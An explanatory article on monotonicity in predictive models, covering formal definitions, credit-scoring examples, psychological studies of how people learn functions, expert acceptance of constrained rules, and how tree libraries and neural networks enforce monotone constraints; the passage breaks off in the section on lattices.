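# Monotonicity in models and explanations: when raising an input moves the output in one direction only

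## What it means for an output to be monotone in an input

A credit score should never get worse because a late payment is removed from the borrower's record. A scoring model that follows this rule for every borrower is monotone in the number of late payments. If that number goes up and everything else about the borrower stays the same, the predicted risk of default may rise or stay the same, but it never falls. The term comes from mathematics, where a monotone function moves in one direction only. People can check this behaviour against common sense without following the model's calculations, which is partly why modellers build it into credit scores. Users often assume that the settings on language models behave similarly.

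Training on data does not by itself make a model monotone. In *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, Wang and Gupta (2020) fitted a simple model to data on 30,000 credit card users in Taiwan, using only marital status and how many months each person was behind on a bill. The model predicted fewer defaults among people five or six months behind than among people two or three months behind. Only 122 training examples involved people three or more months behind, and the model had reproduced the noise in those examples.

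### The definition

Let x stand for all the inputs that describe one case, and f(x) for the model's output on that case. Let x∗ be another case, which has more of one chosen input and equals x in every other. The model is increasing in the chosen input if

f(x) ≤ f(x∗)

for every such pair, and decreasing if the inequality always runs the other way. A pair that breaks the rule is a violation, and a single one is enough to cost the model the property. Chen (2023), in *Can I Trust the Explanations?*, states the definition for several chosen inputs at once, where x∗ must have at least as much of each. In substance this adds little, since one can get from x to x∗ by raising the inputs one after another, and the output never falls along the way. If one input rises while another falls, however, the definition leaves the order open.

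The right direction depends on what the output measures. More accounts paid on time should lower a predicted risk of default but raise a credit score, even if both come from the same model.

Because the inequality allows equality, a model counts as increasing in an input even if it ignores that input. A constant output is both increasing and decreasing in every input. Strict monotonicity rules this out by replacing "at most" with "less than". Without a qualifier, "monotone" has the weaker meaning.

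For a smooth function, the definition means that the slope is never negative. Checking the slope doesn't work for models built from decision trees, because their output changes in steps. The slope is zero almost everywhere, even if the output drops from one step to the next. *DISSOLVR* (2026), a paper on predicting how well substances dissolve, uses such trees, so it states its condition by comparing predictions when one input is raised and all the others are fixed.

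The phrase "all else equal" means that every other input the model receives keeps its value, but a single event in a borrower's life can change several inputs at once. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, released a dataset of homeowners' applications for credit, and a tutorial for AI Explainability 360, IBM's toolkit for explaining models, reproduces FICO's list of inputs with the expected direction of each. One late payment can affect the count of accounts ever 60 days late, the percentage of accounts never late, the months since the last late payment and the worst lateness on record. Removing that payment would change more than one of these. If all the expected directions agree, the definition for several inputs still determines which way the output can move. They don't agree in the published list, which shows risk falling as the number of accounts 60 or 90 days late grows. That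 looks like a mistake. Another problem arises when a borrower's only late payment is removed, because the months since the last one then have no value, so that input has neither risen nor fallen.

### When one input is worse than another

Late payments differ in seriousness. A lender may want a payment more than 60 days late to count for at least as much as one that is 30 to 59 days late, and monotonicity in each count separately does not secure this. The missing requirement is pairwise monotonicity. Write s for the number of serious late payments, m for the number of milder ones and r for the rest of the record. A model of risk has strong pairwise monotonicity if

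f(s, m + c, r) ≤ f(s + c, m, r)

for every starting point and every positive c. Weak pairwise monotonicity demands the same only from starting points where s equals m. (This "weak" has nothing to do with the weak inequality above.)

Sometimes only the weaker version is appropriate. In Chen's example, if an applicant to a science programme has equal scores in mathematics and verbal reasoning, another point in mathematics should help more than another point in verbal reasoning. But an applicant with excellent mathematics and very poor verbal skills may gain more from a verbal point. Late payments call for the strong version, because a longer delay is worse whatever else is on the record.

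*How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?* (Chen and Ye, 2023) uses invented numbers to show how a model can pass the weak test and fail the strong one. The model is additive: it sums separate contributions from two kinds of late payment.

| Late payments on record | Risk, strong pairwise monotonicity | Risk, additive model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| One of 30–59 days | 0.20 | 0.20 |
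| Two of 30–59 days | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| One of more than 60 days | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| One of each | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Two of more than 60 days | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Both models are increasing in each count, and in both, a first serious late payment raises the estimated risk of a borrower with a clean record more than a first mild one does. The models differ only for the borrower with one of each. Under the additive model, this borrower can lower the estimated risk from 0.50 to 0.40 by leaving the milder debt unpaid for another month, until it becomes a serious one. If the training data contain nobody with one of each, the two models fit equally well, so their accuracy does not reveal this problem.

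A model that Chen and Ye trained on a public credit dataset to respect weak pairwise monotonicity had the same fault. An applicant with one payment 30–59 days late, one 60–89 days late and one 90 or more days late received a risk value of 3.9. Moving the 30–59 day payment into the 60–89 day band lowered the value to 3.4.

### Models, explanations and settings

All these examples concern how a model's prediction changes when a fact about a case changes. People also describe explanations as monotone. An attribution method divides a single prediction among the inputs, and it satisfies demand monotonicity if, for example, the share it assigns to the number of late payments grows as that number grows. An attribution method can lack this property even when the model is monotone.

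A system's behaviour can also be monotone in an adjustable setting, such as how strongly an engineer pushes a language model towards some trait, or how much reasoning a user requests before an answer. "All else equal" then means that the system and the prompt stay the same and only the setting changes. Evidence about one of these relations does not carry over to the others. For example, a proof that a credit model is increasing in late payments does not show whether the explanations that accompany its decisions are monotone. Similarly, the direction in which a setting is supposed to move behaviour is only its designer's intention until it is tested.

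### Outputs that vary from run to run

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt under the same setting, so there may be no single f(x) to compare. The usual remedy is to compare expected values, or averages over many runs. Another is to compare the probability of some event. Wang and Gupta do this for models that return yes or no. They require that, for any fixed values of the other inputs, the probability of a yes must not fall as the chosen input rises.

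A more demanding version orders the whole distribution of outputs, requiring that for every threshold t, the probability of an output above t be at least as high at x∗ as at x. Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance. *Isotonic Distributional Regression* (2019) fits distributions to data under this kind of ordering, and *Learning Monotonic Probabilities with a Generative Cost Model* (2025) aims for it using generative models. *Survival Isotonic Distributional Regression* (2026) applies ordered distributions to survival data, which record the time until an event.

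The choice of definition matters because the definitions can disagree. Suppose a low setting always scores 5 out of 10, while a high setting scores 10 in six runs out of ten and 0 in the other four. Raising the setting increases the expected score from 5 to 6 but reduces the probability of scoring at least 5 from 1 to 0.6. The higher setting is therefore better on average but worse for a user who needs a passable answer. Dominance rules out this example, and it also ensures that the mean does not fall. Even when dominance holds, a single run at the higher setting may score lower than a single run at the lower one.

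### The single case and the average

Averages also enter in a second way, over cases. Two kinds of curve make the difference visible. To draw an individual conditional expectation curve, take one case, keep all its other inputs fixed, move the chosen input through a range of values v and plot the model's output f(v, r), where r stands for the other inputs of that case. Each case has its own curve. The partial dependence curve, which the statistician Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001, is the average of these curves over n cases:

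PD(v) = (f(v, r₁) + f(v, r₂) + … + f(v, rₙ)) / n

A model is monotone per case if no individual curve ever moves in the wrong direction, and monotone on average if the partial dependence curve, which is the average of those curves, never does. Per-case monotonicity guarantees average monotonicity, but the reverse is not true. Suppose that raising an input lifts the predicted risk from 0.10 to 0.20 for 80% of cases and lowers it from 0.30 to 0.20 for the remaining 20%. The average prediction then rises from 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.14 to 0.20, even though the prediction falls for one case in five.

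Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, proposed the individual curves because the average can hide this. In one simulation, the outcome rose with an input at a slope of 5 when a third variable was zero or above, and fell equally steeply when that variable was negative. They trained a model on 1,000 simulated cases. Its partial dependence curve was nearly flat, as if the input did not matter, while some individual curves rose and others fell. Their example from real data is closer to the arithmetic above. A neural network trained on ratings of some 5,000 Portuguese white wines predicted, on average, higher scores for wines with higher pH. The predicted score generally rose with pH among the more alcoholic wines but fell for many of the weaker ones.

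For some of those weaker wines, the curve turned upwards again at high pH, where the data contained no such wines. Varying one input while keeping the others fixed can produce combinations that nobody has observed, and the formal definition covers those too, unless one restricts it to plausible cases.

Raw averages by group can neither confirm nor refute monotonicity in a model, because people in different groups can also differ in other inputs. Wang and Gupta construct admissions scores that never fall as a student's poverty level rises, so long as the student's other recorded trait stays the same. Yet the average score drops by 1.2 points between two neighbouring poverty levels, because nine-tenths of the less poor group have the trait that earns the higher score, compared with one-tenth of the poorer group. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every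 subgroup reverses in the totals.

### What the property does not promise

Monotonicity fixes the direction of an input's effect but not its size. In the middle column of the table above, a first serious late payment adds 0.30 to the risk and a second adds only 0.10, so the effect is not linear. Monotonicity also allows interactions, where the effect of one input depends on the value of another. A mild late payment adds 0.20 to the risk for a clean record, but only 0.05 for a record that already has a serious late payment.

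Strong pairwise monotonicity can make interactions between inputs necessary. Chen and Ye prove that in a smooth additive model, if the contribution of the more serious input levels off completely at any point, the milder input can have no effect anywhere. In credit data, the effect of each additional late payment often shrinks as late payments accumulate. An additive model can then keep the right order between the more serious and milder kinds of late payment only by ignoring the milder kind.

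The most common misreading, and probably the most harmful, is to assume that if a model's output falls as an input rises, raising that input in the world would lower the outcome. *Causal Dependence Plots* (Loftus, Bynum and Hansen, 2023) gives an invented example in which parental income P affects school funding F, and both affect graduates' starting salary S. Leaving out random noise, F = 2P³ and S = F − P². At fixed funding, more income means a lower salary, so a model that had learned the second equation exactly would be decreasing in income. But funding rises with income in this example. Substituting the first equation into the second gives S = 2P³ − P², which increases with income once P passes one third. The model would be right about the effect of income at fixed funding, but a reader who concluded that richer parents lead to lower salaries would be wrong over most of the range. Trained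 models can also get the direct effect wrong. When trained on data of this kind, a random forest, which averages many decision trees, predicted that salary rises with income at fixed funding.

The question makes no sense for inputs that cannot vary separately. Loftus and colleagues give the example of population, GDP and GDP per capita, which define one another, so no one can vary one while the other two stay fixed. For inputs that can vary separately, *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives a condition, due to Zhao and Hastie, under which a partial dependence curve estimates a causal effect. The other inputs must satisfy the back-door criterion. Roughly, they must account for the common causes of the chosen input and the outcome, and they must include nothing that the chosen input affects. If income is the chosen input, including school funding violates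 the second requirement, because income affects school funding.

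## Why people find one-directional behaviour easy to understand

If a lender's model is monotone, someone who has never seen it can work out many of its decisions from a few others. Suppose the lender refuses everyone whose predicted risk exceeds a fixed cut-off, and predicted risk never falls with more late payments and never rises with a longer credit history. If the lender refuses someone with three late payments, it will also refuse an applicant with four and an otherwise identical record, because that applicant's predicted risk is at least as high.

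This is inference by dominance. Among applicants who are identical on the other inputs, one refusal implies a refusal for everyone who is no better on the monotone inputs, and one approval implies an approval for everyone who is no worse. The table below starts from two known decisions by a model that also uses the purpose of the loan, which has no agreed direction.

| Late payments | Years of credit history | Purpose | Decision | Grounds |
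|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | Car | Refusal | Observed |
| 1 | 4 | Car | Approval | Observed |
| 4 | 6 | Car | Refusal | More late payments than the applicant known to be refused |
| 3 | 2 | Car | Refusal | Shorter history than the applicant known to be refused |
| 0 | 9 | Car | Approval | Better on both inputs than the applicant known to be approved |
| 2 | 5 | Car | Unknown | Better on one input and worse on the other than either known applicant |
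| 5 | 1 | Home repairs | Unknown | Different purpose |

If late payments range from 0 to 9 and credit history from 0 to 19 whole years, car loan applicants can have 200 combinations of the two. The refusal determines the outcome for 49 of these combinations and the approval for another 32, so the two decisions determine 81 outcomes, compared with only two if the model were not monotonic.

Comparisons between applicants become less useful as the number of inputs grows. If the inputs are independent and never tie, the chance that one of two randomly chosen applicants is better on all d inputs is 2 × (1/2)ᵈ, which is one half for two inputs but 1 in 512 for ten. The chance is higher in real records, because someone with many late payments tends to look worse on other inputs too. Even so, when a model has dozens of inputs, most pairs of applicants probably can't be ordered this way.

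This problem does not arise when people predict only which way the output will move when one case changes. However many inputs the model has, an applicant knows in advance that one fewer late payment, all else equal, cannot raise the predicted risk, but not whether the risk will fall far enough to change the decision.

Both kinds of inference require the model to be monotone in every case. If it is monotone only on average, the applicant with four late payments may be an exception.

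### How people learn relations between two quantities

The logic is sound, but it does not show that people find such behaviour easy to grasp. Most of the evidence on that comes from psychological studies of function learning, which is how people learn the relation between two quantities. In a typical experiment, the participant sees a value of one quantity, guesses the matching value of the other and learns the right answer. After many rounds, the experimenter tests the participant on new values.

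Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2015) review about fifty years of these experiments in *A rational model of function learning*. People learn rising relations more easily than falling ones, and they have the most trouble with relations that change direction. They also usually learn straight lines more easily than curves. The review cites Brehmer (1974), among others, for the difficulty with changes of direction. Brehmer also asked people to judge how probable different kinds of relation were, and their judgments fitted the same pattern.

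Schulz, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing the Perceived Predictability of Functions*, cite the same work by Brehmer for the opposite claim, that non-monotonic functions are easier to learn than monotonic ones. This is almost certainly a slip. León Villagrá, Preda and Lucas (2018), in *Data Availability and Function Extrapolation*, list four other studies in which people had difficulty with non-linear and especially non-monotonic relations. Lucas co-wrote both papers that contradict the claim, so the two are not fully independent, but the measured errors also suggest that non-monotonic functions are harder to learn.

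Some of those errors come from DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997) and others from Byun (1995). The figures below, which Lucas and colleagues reproduce, are the average distance between people's answers and the true relation.

| Experiment | Straight line | Curves that keep one direction | Curves that change direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeLosh and colleagues | 0.10 | Exponential 0.15 | Quadratic 0.24 |
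| Byun, experiment 1A | 0.15 | Power 0.20 and 0.23, logarithmic 0.30, logistic 0.39 | None |
| Byun, experiment 1B | 0.20 | Square root 0.35 | None |
| Byun, experiment 2 | 0.18 | None | Quadratic 0.28, cyclic 0.68 |

Only DeLosh and colleagues tested all three kinds of relation in one experiment, and their participants did worst on the curve that changed direction. But a relation that keeps one direction can still be hard to learn. Byun's participants made larger errors on the logistic curve, an S-shape that only rises, than other participants made on either quadratic. Comparing separate experiments is risky, but the errors for straight lines were fairly close across Byun's three experiments, so a difference in scale is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

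DeLosh and colleagues also asked people for predictions well outside the range they had seen, where expectations matter more because the data give less guidance. People tended to continue in a straight line. In one case Lucas and colleagues describe, people who had learned from a quadratic curve made predictions that fell, on average, between the true curve and a straight line through the nearest examples.

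Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky (2007) isolated these expectations by passing data along a chain of people. Each person learned from a set of points and then made predictions, which became the next person's training data. Over enough steps, people's expectations replace the original data. The chains started from a rising line, a falling line, a U-shape or random points. Whatever the starting data, later participants tended to predict the line y = x. Falling lines often lasted several steps, which suggests that people find them plausible too.

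Lucas and colleagues account for such results with a rational model, a description of how an ideal learner would combine prior expectations with data. The learner gives each family of relations a starting weight, multiplies it by how probable the observed data are under that family, and predicts from the result. León Villagrá and colleagues used weights closely modelled on this work:

- 8 for lines close to y = x
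- 1 for falling lines
- 0.1 for quadratic curves
- 0.01 for periodic curves
- 0.01 for a flexible family of smooth curves

Rising lines begin with 8/9.12, or about 88%, of the total weight. The learner considers a quadratic curve and a rising line equally likely only when the data are 80 times more probable under the curve.

None of these families is defined by monotonicity. Lines never change direction, so a strong expectation of lines could by itself make people appear to prefer monotone relations. The model's success in ranking relations by difficulty does not show whether people prefer monotonicity itself. Its errors correlate with human errors at 0.92 across the experiments in the review, but a version restricted to quadratic curves reaches 0.93.

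The preference for lines also seems to come partly from the limits of memory, as people apparently fall back on the line they expect when they cannot see the data. León Villagrá and colleagues gave 322 adults 40 training points and then asked for 40 predictions beyond them. Some participants could see all the training points on a scatter plot throughout. For a second group, each point disappeared after they had answered, and a third group saw the values as bars, one pair at a time. The average error was 0.10 with the points in view and 0.19 in each of the other two conditions.

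This matters for models because applicants and doctors usually see a model's outputs one at a time, much like the participants whose points disappeared. An unexpected change of direction would be hard for them to notice. A plotted curve might make the change easy to follow. If so, monotonicity most helps people who never see such a plot.

### Rising, straight or monotone?

Experiments with children help separate these possibilities. Zhou, Gelpí and colleagues (2025), in *Preschool Children's Learning and Generalization of Continuous Causal Functions*, showed 48 four- and five-year-olds a machine that played music when someone placed a block on it. The blocks were cubes with sides of 1 to 11 centimetres, and the length of the music depended on their size. Each child tried five blocks, then compared pairs that included untried blocks and said which block would make the music last longer, or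 whether it would last the same time for both. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Effect of block size on length of music | Monotone? | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rises in a straight line | Yes | 84% |
| Rises in a single step | Yes | 66% |
| Falls in a straight line | Yes | 31% |
| Rises, then falls | No | 18% |

The results fit an expectation that more of the cause brings more of the effect. Children should have done well on the falling line if they expected only that the effect would move in one direction, and better on it than on the step if they expected straight lines. The task could not separate straight lines from other steadily rising relations, because "the larger block" was the right answer to every question in both cases.

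The order of the trials weakens this evidence. Every child saw the rising line first and then one of the other relations. A child who applied the rising rule to the second machine would have scored 50% on the step, 25% on the relation that rises and falls, and 0% on the falling line. Only 16 children saw each of these relations, and the 95% confidence interval for the step score runs from 49% to 80%, so reusing the first rule could explain much of that score. It cannot explain every answer, because children chose "the same" more often for the step than for the rising line. Memory also mattered. Among the 32 children who correctly recalled two blocks they had already tried on each machine, the score on the falling line was 58%.

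Adults can learn falling relations, but they also find them harder than rising ones. The experiments suggest that people would learn the effect of late payments faster from a predicted risk, which rises with late payments, than from a credit score, which falls. This is a guess, because the experiments used abstract quantities or toys, not credit displays.

Smoothness, like monotonicity, can make a relation seem predictable. Schulz and colleagues showed 47 people 50 scatter plots each and asked them to rate, from 0 to 100, how well they could predict a new point. The underlying curves were random and could change direction. Ratings rose with the smoothness of the curve (an average correlation of 0.36) and fell with noise (−0.24), while the number of points made almost no difference. A gentle curve with one turn may therefore seem more predictable than a monotone relation that jumps at irregular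 intervals, which a model built from decision trees can produce.

### Whether experts accept monotone models

Function-learning experiments usually don't tell participants what the quantities mean. But doctors and lenders have firm beliefs about their inputs, and a model can contradict those beliefs. The earliest direct evidence of this comes from dementia screening. Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (1997), in *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases*, trained a program to produce short lists of if-then rules from patients' age, sex, education and answers on two cognitive tests. Some of the rules were strange, such as one that classified a patient as normal if they had more than five years of education, did not know the date and could not name a nearby street.

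The researchers then barred the program from using any test in the unexpected direction, so that a wrong answer could count only as a sign of impairment. Accuracy barely changed, from 90.6% to 90.7%. The average list went from 4.65 tests, 2.13 of them used in the unexpected direction, to 4.30 tests, with none used that way.

Two neurologists read 16 lists of each kind, on separate sheets in random order, and rated from 0 to 10 how willing they would be to follow each list in screening.

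| | Lists without the constraint | Lists with the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Neurologist who had worked on the project for about a year | 3.25 | 5.56 |
| Neurologist with no connection to the project | 0.25 | 2.38 |

The second neurologist's ratings are the better evidence, because the first knew that the research was about making rules comprehensible. Both neurologists' ratings were more closely related to the number of wrong-way tests than to the length of the list. But a rating of 2.38 out of 10 is still very low, so the expected directions made the rules less objectionable to this neurologist but not acceptable.

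The same researchers later extended the comparison to a second dataset, on the risk of intellectual disability. *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts* (2001) reports that experts were on average more willing to use the constrained rules, and that these rules were at least as accurate as the others.

*From Computer Data to Human Knowledge* describes another of Pazzani's projects, which included experiments with linear equations, in which each input has a fixed coefficient. Ordinary regression sometimes gives an input a coefficient with an unexpected sign, so that a factor that should count in someone's favour counts against them. People were more willing to use equations from a constrained method that avoided this, and the predictions were about as accurate. Every linear equation is monotone in every input, whether the signs are right or wrong, so people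 were choosing models that agreed with what they already believed rather than choosing monotone models over non-monotone ones.

Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, used the records of 85,432 patients to predict whether someone would be alive ten years after treatment for prostate cancer. Clinicians expect that a more advanced cancer stage will never raise predicted survival, all else equal, but models trained without constraints broke this rule. The researchers surveyed clinicians about which inputs should have a fixed direction and trained a second model constrained to follow those directions, with no loss of performance.

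In a randomised experiment, they then asked clinicians which model they preferred for individual patients. Because a predicted chance of survival is a single number that gives clinicians little basis for choosing between two models, the researchers showed them selected information about how each model had arrived at its prediction. The difference in clinical interpretation became more apparent as the models differed more in how they made predictions for a patient. A clinician who sees only patients for whom the two models work in much the same way may therefore miss a violation that is serious in principle.

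This evidence is weak support for how confidently people recommend monotonicity. The Alan Turing Institute's *Monotonicity Constraints*, a guide for practitioners, says the constraints make models more trustworthy and interpretable. *RMI-RRG* (2024), a paper on how to choose such constraints, asserts that people react "quite viscerally" to violations and connect them with unfairness. The medical studies make this reaction plausible among experts, but they did not measure how well anyone understood a model.

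### Acceptance, understanding and the size of an effect

Willingness to use a rule is a poor measure of understanding. A neurologist can understand a rule that treats not knowing the date as a sign of health, and reject it because she understands it. Someone else may accept a model because each input moves the output in the direction they expect, but have little idea what it will predict. If their expectation is wrong, a model with the same error will look more credible than one without it.

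One way to test whether people understand a credit model is to show them a few of its decisions and ask them to predict which of two new applicants it would give the higher risk. Zhou and colleagues used a similar task with their music machine. The test would need to allow the answer "unknown", because inference by dominance often can't determine which applicant has the higher predicted risk. Someone who always chose an applicant could be overestimating what monotonicity implies.

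People may also feel sure about the size of an effect when they know only its direction. The experiments on extrapolation give some reason to expect this, since people tend to continue a trend in a straight line, and monotone models are often far from straight. In Chen and Ye's invented example, a first serious late payment raised the risk by 0.30 and a second by only 0.10. Someone who saw only the first increase and extended the line would expect the second to be just as large. The opposite error could harm the borrower more. A borrower who has one of two such payments removed sees the risk fall by 0.10 and might reasonably expect the same drop from removing the other, which would in fact lower the risk by 0.30.

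## How a model is forced to be monotone

Ordinary training does not guarantee monotonicity for every borrower, so modellers restrict the models that training can produce. In the main software libraries for tree-based models, they set an option that assigns each input 1 for increasing, −1 for decreasing or 0 for no constraint. How the constraint works depends on the type of model.

### Decision trees

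A decision tree sorts cases with yes-or-no questions, such as whether a borrower has more than one late payment. Each question splits a group of training cases in two. The final groups are called leaves, and every case in a leaf gets the same output. Gradient boosting trains many small trees in sequence, each to correct the errors of those before it, and adds up their outputs. In a credit model the total is usually the log-odds of default, which a fixed, increasing formula converts into a probability.

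Suppose the model's output must increase with the number of late payments. The software tests a split between borrowers with at most one late payment and those with more, and the outputs that best fit the two groups are −0.2 and 0.3. The group with more late payments has the higher output, so the software accepts the split. If that group's output had been lower, the software would have rejected the split and tried another.

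Checking each split on its own does not make the tree monotone. Suppose income is unconstrained, and a quarter of the borrowers with at most one late payment have low incomes. The software then splits this group by income, with outputs of 0.4 for low incomes and −0.4 for the rest (the average is still −0.2). No rule about late payments applies to this split. But a low-income borrower with one late payment now gets 0.4, while a low-income borrower with three gets 0.3.

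To prevent this, the software passes bounds down the tree. After accepting the first split, it takes the midpoint of the two outputs, (−0.2 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.05. Leaves that later grow on the left can output at most 0.05, and leaves on the right must output at least 0.05.

| Borrowers | Output with the order check alone | Output with the midpoint as well |
|---|---|---|
| At most one late payment, low income | 0.40 | 0.05 |
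| At most one late payment, higher income | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| More than one late payment, any income | 0.30 | 0.30 |

These bounds are enough to make the whole tree monotone. Two borrowers who differ only in late payments follow the same path until a question separates them. That question must be about late payments, because they would answer any other question alike. After that split, the borrower with fewer late payments cannot get a prediction above the split's midpoint, and the other cannot get one below it.

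A sum of such trees is monotone too, because if raising an input never lowers any tree's output, it cannot lower the total. Forcing every tree to be monotone is stricter than necessary, since the total can rise even when one tree's output falls, as long as the other trees offset the decrease. It also prevents the difference in log-odds between two borrowers who differ only in late payments from shrinking as training adds trees. If the early trees exaggerate the effect of late payments, no later tree can reduce it. Boosting usually scales down each tree's contribution, which makes a large overshoot less likely.

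### Looser bounds

The midpoint rule often restricts a tree more than monotonicity requires. Auguste, Smirnov and Malory (2020), in *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees*, give an example in which the output must increase with one of two inputs. The first split, on that input, gives outputs of 0.3 on the left and 0.6 on the right. A split on the other input then divides the right side into parts with outputs of 0.5 and 0.8. A group of points on the left has a true value of 0.7 and is directly comparable only with the part on the right whose output is 0.8. Predicting 0.7 for this group would not violate monotonicity, but the midpoint rule caps the prediction at 0.45.

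Auguste and his co-authors proposed two looser methods for LightGBM, one of the main boosting libraries, which at the time used only the midpoint.

| Method | Cap on the group | Prediction for the group |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of the first split | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Faster method: lowest output on the right | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Slower method: lowest output among comparable cases on the right | 0.8 | 0.7 |

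Both methods must update their bounds as the tree grows, because a later split can invalidate an earlier bound. When the right side had a single output of 0.6, everything on the left was capped at 0.6. Once the right side contained a leaf at 0.5, the faster method had to lower the cap to 0.5. So after every new split, the software goes back up the tree, and at each split on a constrained input, it goes down the opposite branch and updates the bounds there. The midpoint rule avoids this work because it fixes a permanent boundary between the two sides. Auguste and colleagues found that the slower method could double the training time in the worst cases.

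They also proposed penalizing constrained splits near the top of a tree. The software chooses splits by how much each improves the fit, but this measure doesn't account for the restrictions a split places on everything below it. Their formula multiplies the improvement from a constrained split by a factor that grows with depth. With the penalty set to 2, the factor is 0 on the first two levels, which effectively rules out constrained splits there, then 0.5 on the third level and 0.75 on the fourth.

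LightGBM's guide to its options, *Parameters*, now lists three methods, "basic", "intermediate" and "advanced", which correspond to the rows of the table. The default is still "basic", although the guide warns that it over-constrains predictions. Modellers who keep the default may blame monotonicity for a loss of accuracy that comes partly from the midpoint rule.

### Differences between the libraries

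Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, compares how the three most popular boosting libraries enforce monotonicity. XGBoost and LightGBM mainly restrict candidate splits and bound leaf values. CatBoost grows symmetric trees, which use the same split at every node on a level, and according to Koklev it preserves monotonicity through a form of shrinkage that adjusts the leaf values after each round. That account is probably incomplete, because if shrinkage multiplies every leaf by the same positive number, it cannot correct leaves in the wrong order.

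The documentation of the three libraries also differs in what it covers.

| | XGBoost | LightGBM | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints on categorical inputs | Not covered | Impossible | Impossible |
| Missing values of a constrained input | Not covered | Not covered | Below every other value, by default |
| Other limits | Trees may be too shallow | No guarantee if leaves contain linear models | Only on ordinary processors, not graphics processors |

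A categorical input with no order, such as occupation, can't be raised or lowered. If the categories have an order, a modeller can code them as numbers. In their tests on American census data, Auguste and colleagues dropped the category for level of education and constrained the equivalent numerical column. H2O, another machine-learning platform, restricts constraints to numerical columns even when it runs XGBoost. Its *monotone_constraints* page also describes an optional check that each parent's prediction lies between those of its children, but the faulty tree in the example above would pass it.

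Missing values can cause a more serious problem. By default, CatBoost treats a missing value as lower than every known one. This is harmless for some inputs, but not for the number of months since a borrower's last late payment. Predicted risk should fall as that number grows, so the modeller sets a decreasing constraint. A borrower who has never paid late has no value in this column, and CatBoost treats the missing value as less than zero months. The constraint then guarantees that this borrower's predicted risk is at least as high as that of someone who paid late this month, all else equal. The modeller can avoid this by setting CatBoost to treat missing values in that column as the highest. Users of XGBoost and LightGBM should test how a missing value compares with known ones, because the documentation of their constraints is unclear on this.

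LightGBM can also fit a small linear model in each leaf instead of a constant. With this option on, it applies the monotonicity constraint when it chooses the splits but not when it fits the linear models, so the output may still move the wrong way inside a leaf.

The warning in XGBoost's *Monotonic Constraints* concerns a method that speeds up training by grouping an input's values into bins and considering splits only at the bin edges. If the constraint rules out all of these splits, the branch stops growing. Using more bins reduces the problem. XGBoost 3.4.0 added constraints for trees that predict several outputs at once. If two groups come out in the wrong order on one output, XGBoost gives both the same value for that output, within the bounds inherited from higher up the tree. The split can still separate the groups on the other outputs.

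A tree's predictions also stay constant beyond the range of its training data. If no borrower in the data had more than nine late payments, someone with fifteen gets the same prediction as someone with nine. The definition of monotonicity allows this. But Tan (2026), in *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility*, found that tree-based scores built on a few summary inputs stopped changing beyond that range, while a strictly increasing model continued to rank the cases.

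### Networks with non-negative weights

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of units. Each unit multiplies its input values by adjustable weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a fixed function, the activation, to the total. If no weight is negative and the activation never decreases, raising any input never lowers the network's output. Raising an input cannot lower any total in the first layer, so it cannot lower that layer's outputs, and the same reasoning applies to each later layer. If raising an input should lower the output, the modeller first reverses that input's sign. An input without a constraint can have weights of either sign in the first layer.

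Training changes the weights in small steps and could easily push one below zero. A common solution is to train an unrestricted number v and calculate the weight from it. *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models* (Cooper, Nadali and colleagues, 2026) uses log(1 + eᵛ), which is positive for every v. *MonoCon* (Gokhale, 2025) squares v instead.

These networks are monotone, but with ReLU, the most common activation, they cannot represent every monotone curve. ReLU returns zero for a negative total and leaves a positive one unchanged. It is convex, meaning that its slope never decreases. Adding convex functions with non-negative weights gives another convex function, and so does applying ReLU to a convex function. The network's output can therefore rise at a constant or increasing rate, but it can never level off.

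In credit data, risk often levels off, as with Chen and Ye's risks of 0, 0.30 and 0.40 for zero, one and two serious late payments. A convex curve cannot rise by 0.30 and then by only 0.10. Its best least-squares fit is a straight line through 0.03, 0.23 and 0.43, which overstates the risk of borrowers with a clean record and understates the effect of a first late payment. Most credit models convert the network's output from log-odds to a probability, but that conversion levels off only above 50%. Below that, it is also convex, which makes the problem worse for most borrowers.

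S-shaped activations have an upper limit, so the output can level off. But they are nearly flat at both ends, where small changes to the weights have almost no effect and training slows down. An older alternative is the min-max network, which Sill introduced in 1997. It divides rising linear functions into groups, takes the minimum within each group, and outputs the largest of those minimums. For example, if n is the number of serious late payments, the smaller of 0.3n and 0.2 + 0.1n is exactly 0, 0.30 and 0.40 for n = 0, 1 and 2.

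Tan credits Runje and Shankaranarayana (2023) with removing the bias towards convex curves by combining activations that level off with others that do not. A mirror image of ReLU shows why this helps. It returns min(0, z) for a total z, so it rises until z reaches zero and is flat from there on. With non-negative weights throughout, a network can now compute

risk = 0.2 + 0.1n + 0.2 × min(0, n − 1)

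which again gives 0, 0.30 and 0.40.

Sartor and colleagues (2025) took this approach further and proved universal approximation, meaning that with enough units the network can approximate any continuous monotone function on a bounded range as closely as desired. Earlier proofs for networks of this kind relied on activations bounded both above and below. They avoided this requirement by alternating the side on which the activations go flat. For example, if one layer applies ReLU and the next applies its mirror image, the network can compute 1 + min(0, max(0, z) − 1), which is 0 for negative z, rises to 1 and then stays there. This function levels off at both ends like an S-shaped activation, although ReLU and its mirror image each level off at only one.

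### Lattices

A lattice is a lookup table that fills in the values between its entries. Suppose a model has two inputs, late payments and debt, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The table then needs four entries, one for each corner of the square of possible inputs.

| | Lowest debt | Highest debt |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest late payments | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Most late payments | 0.4 | 0.8 |

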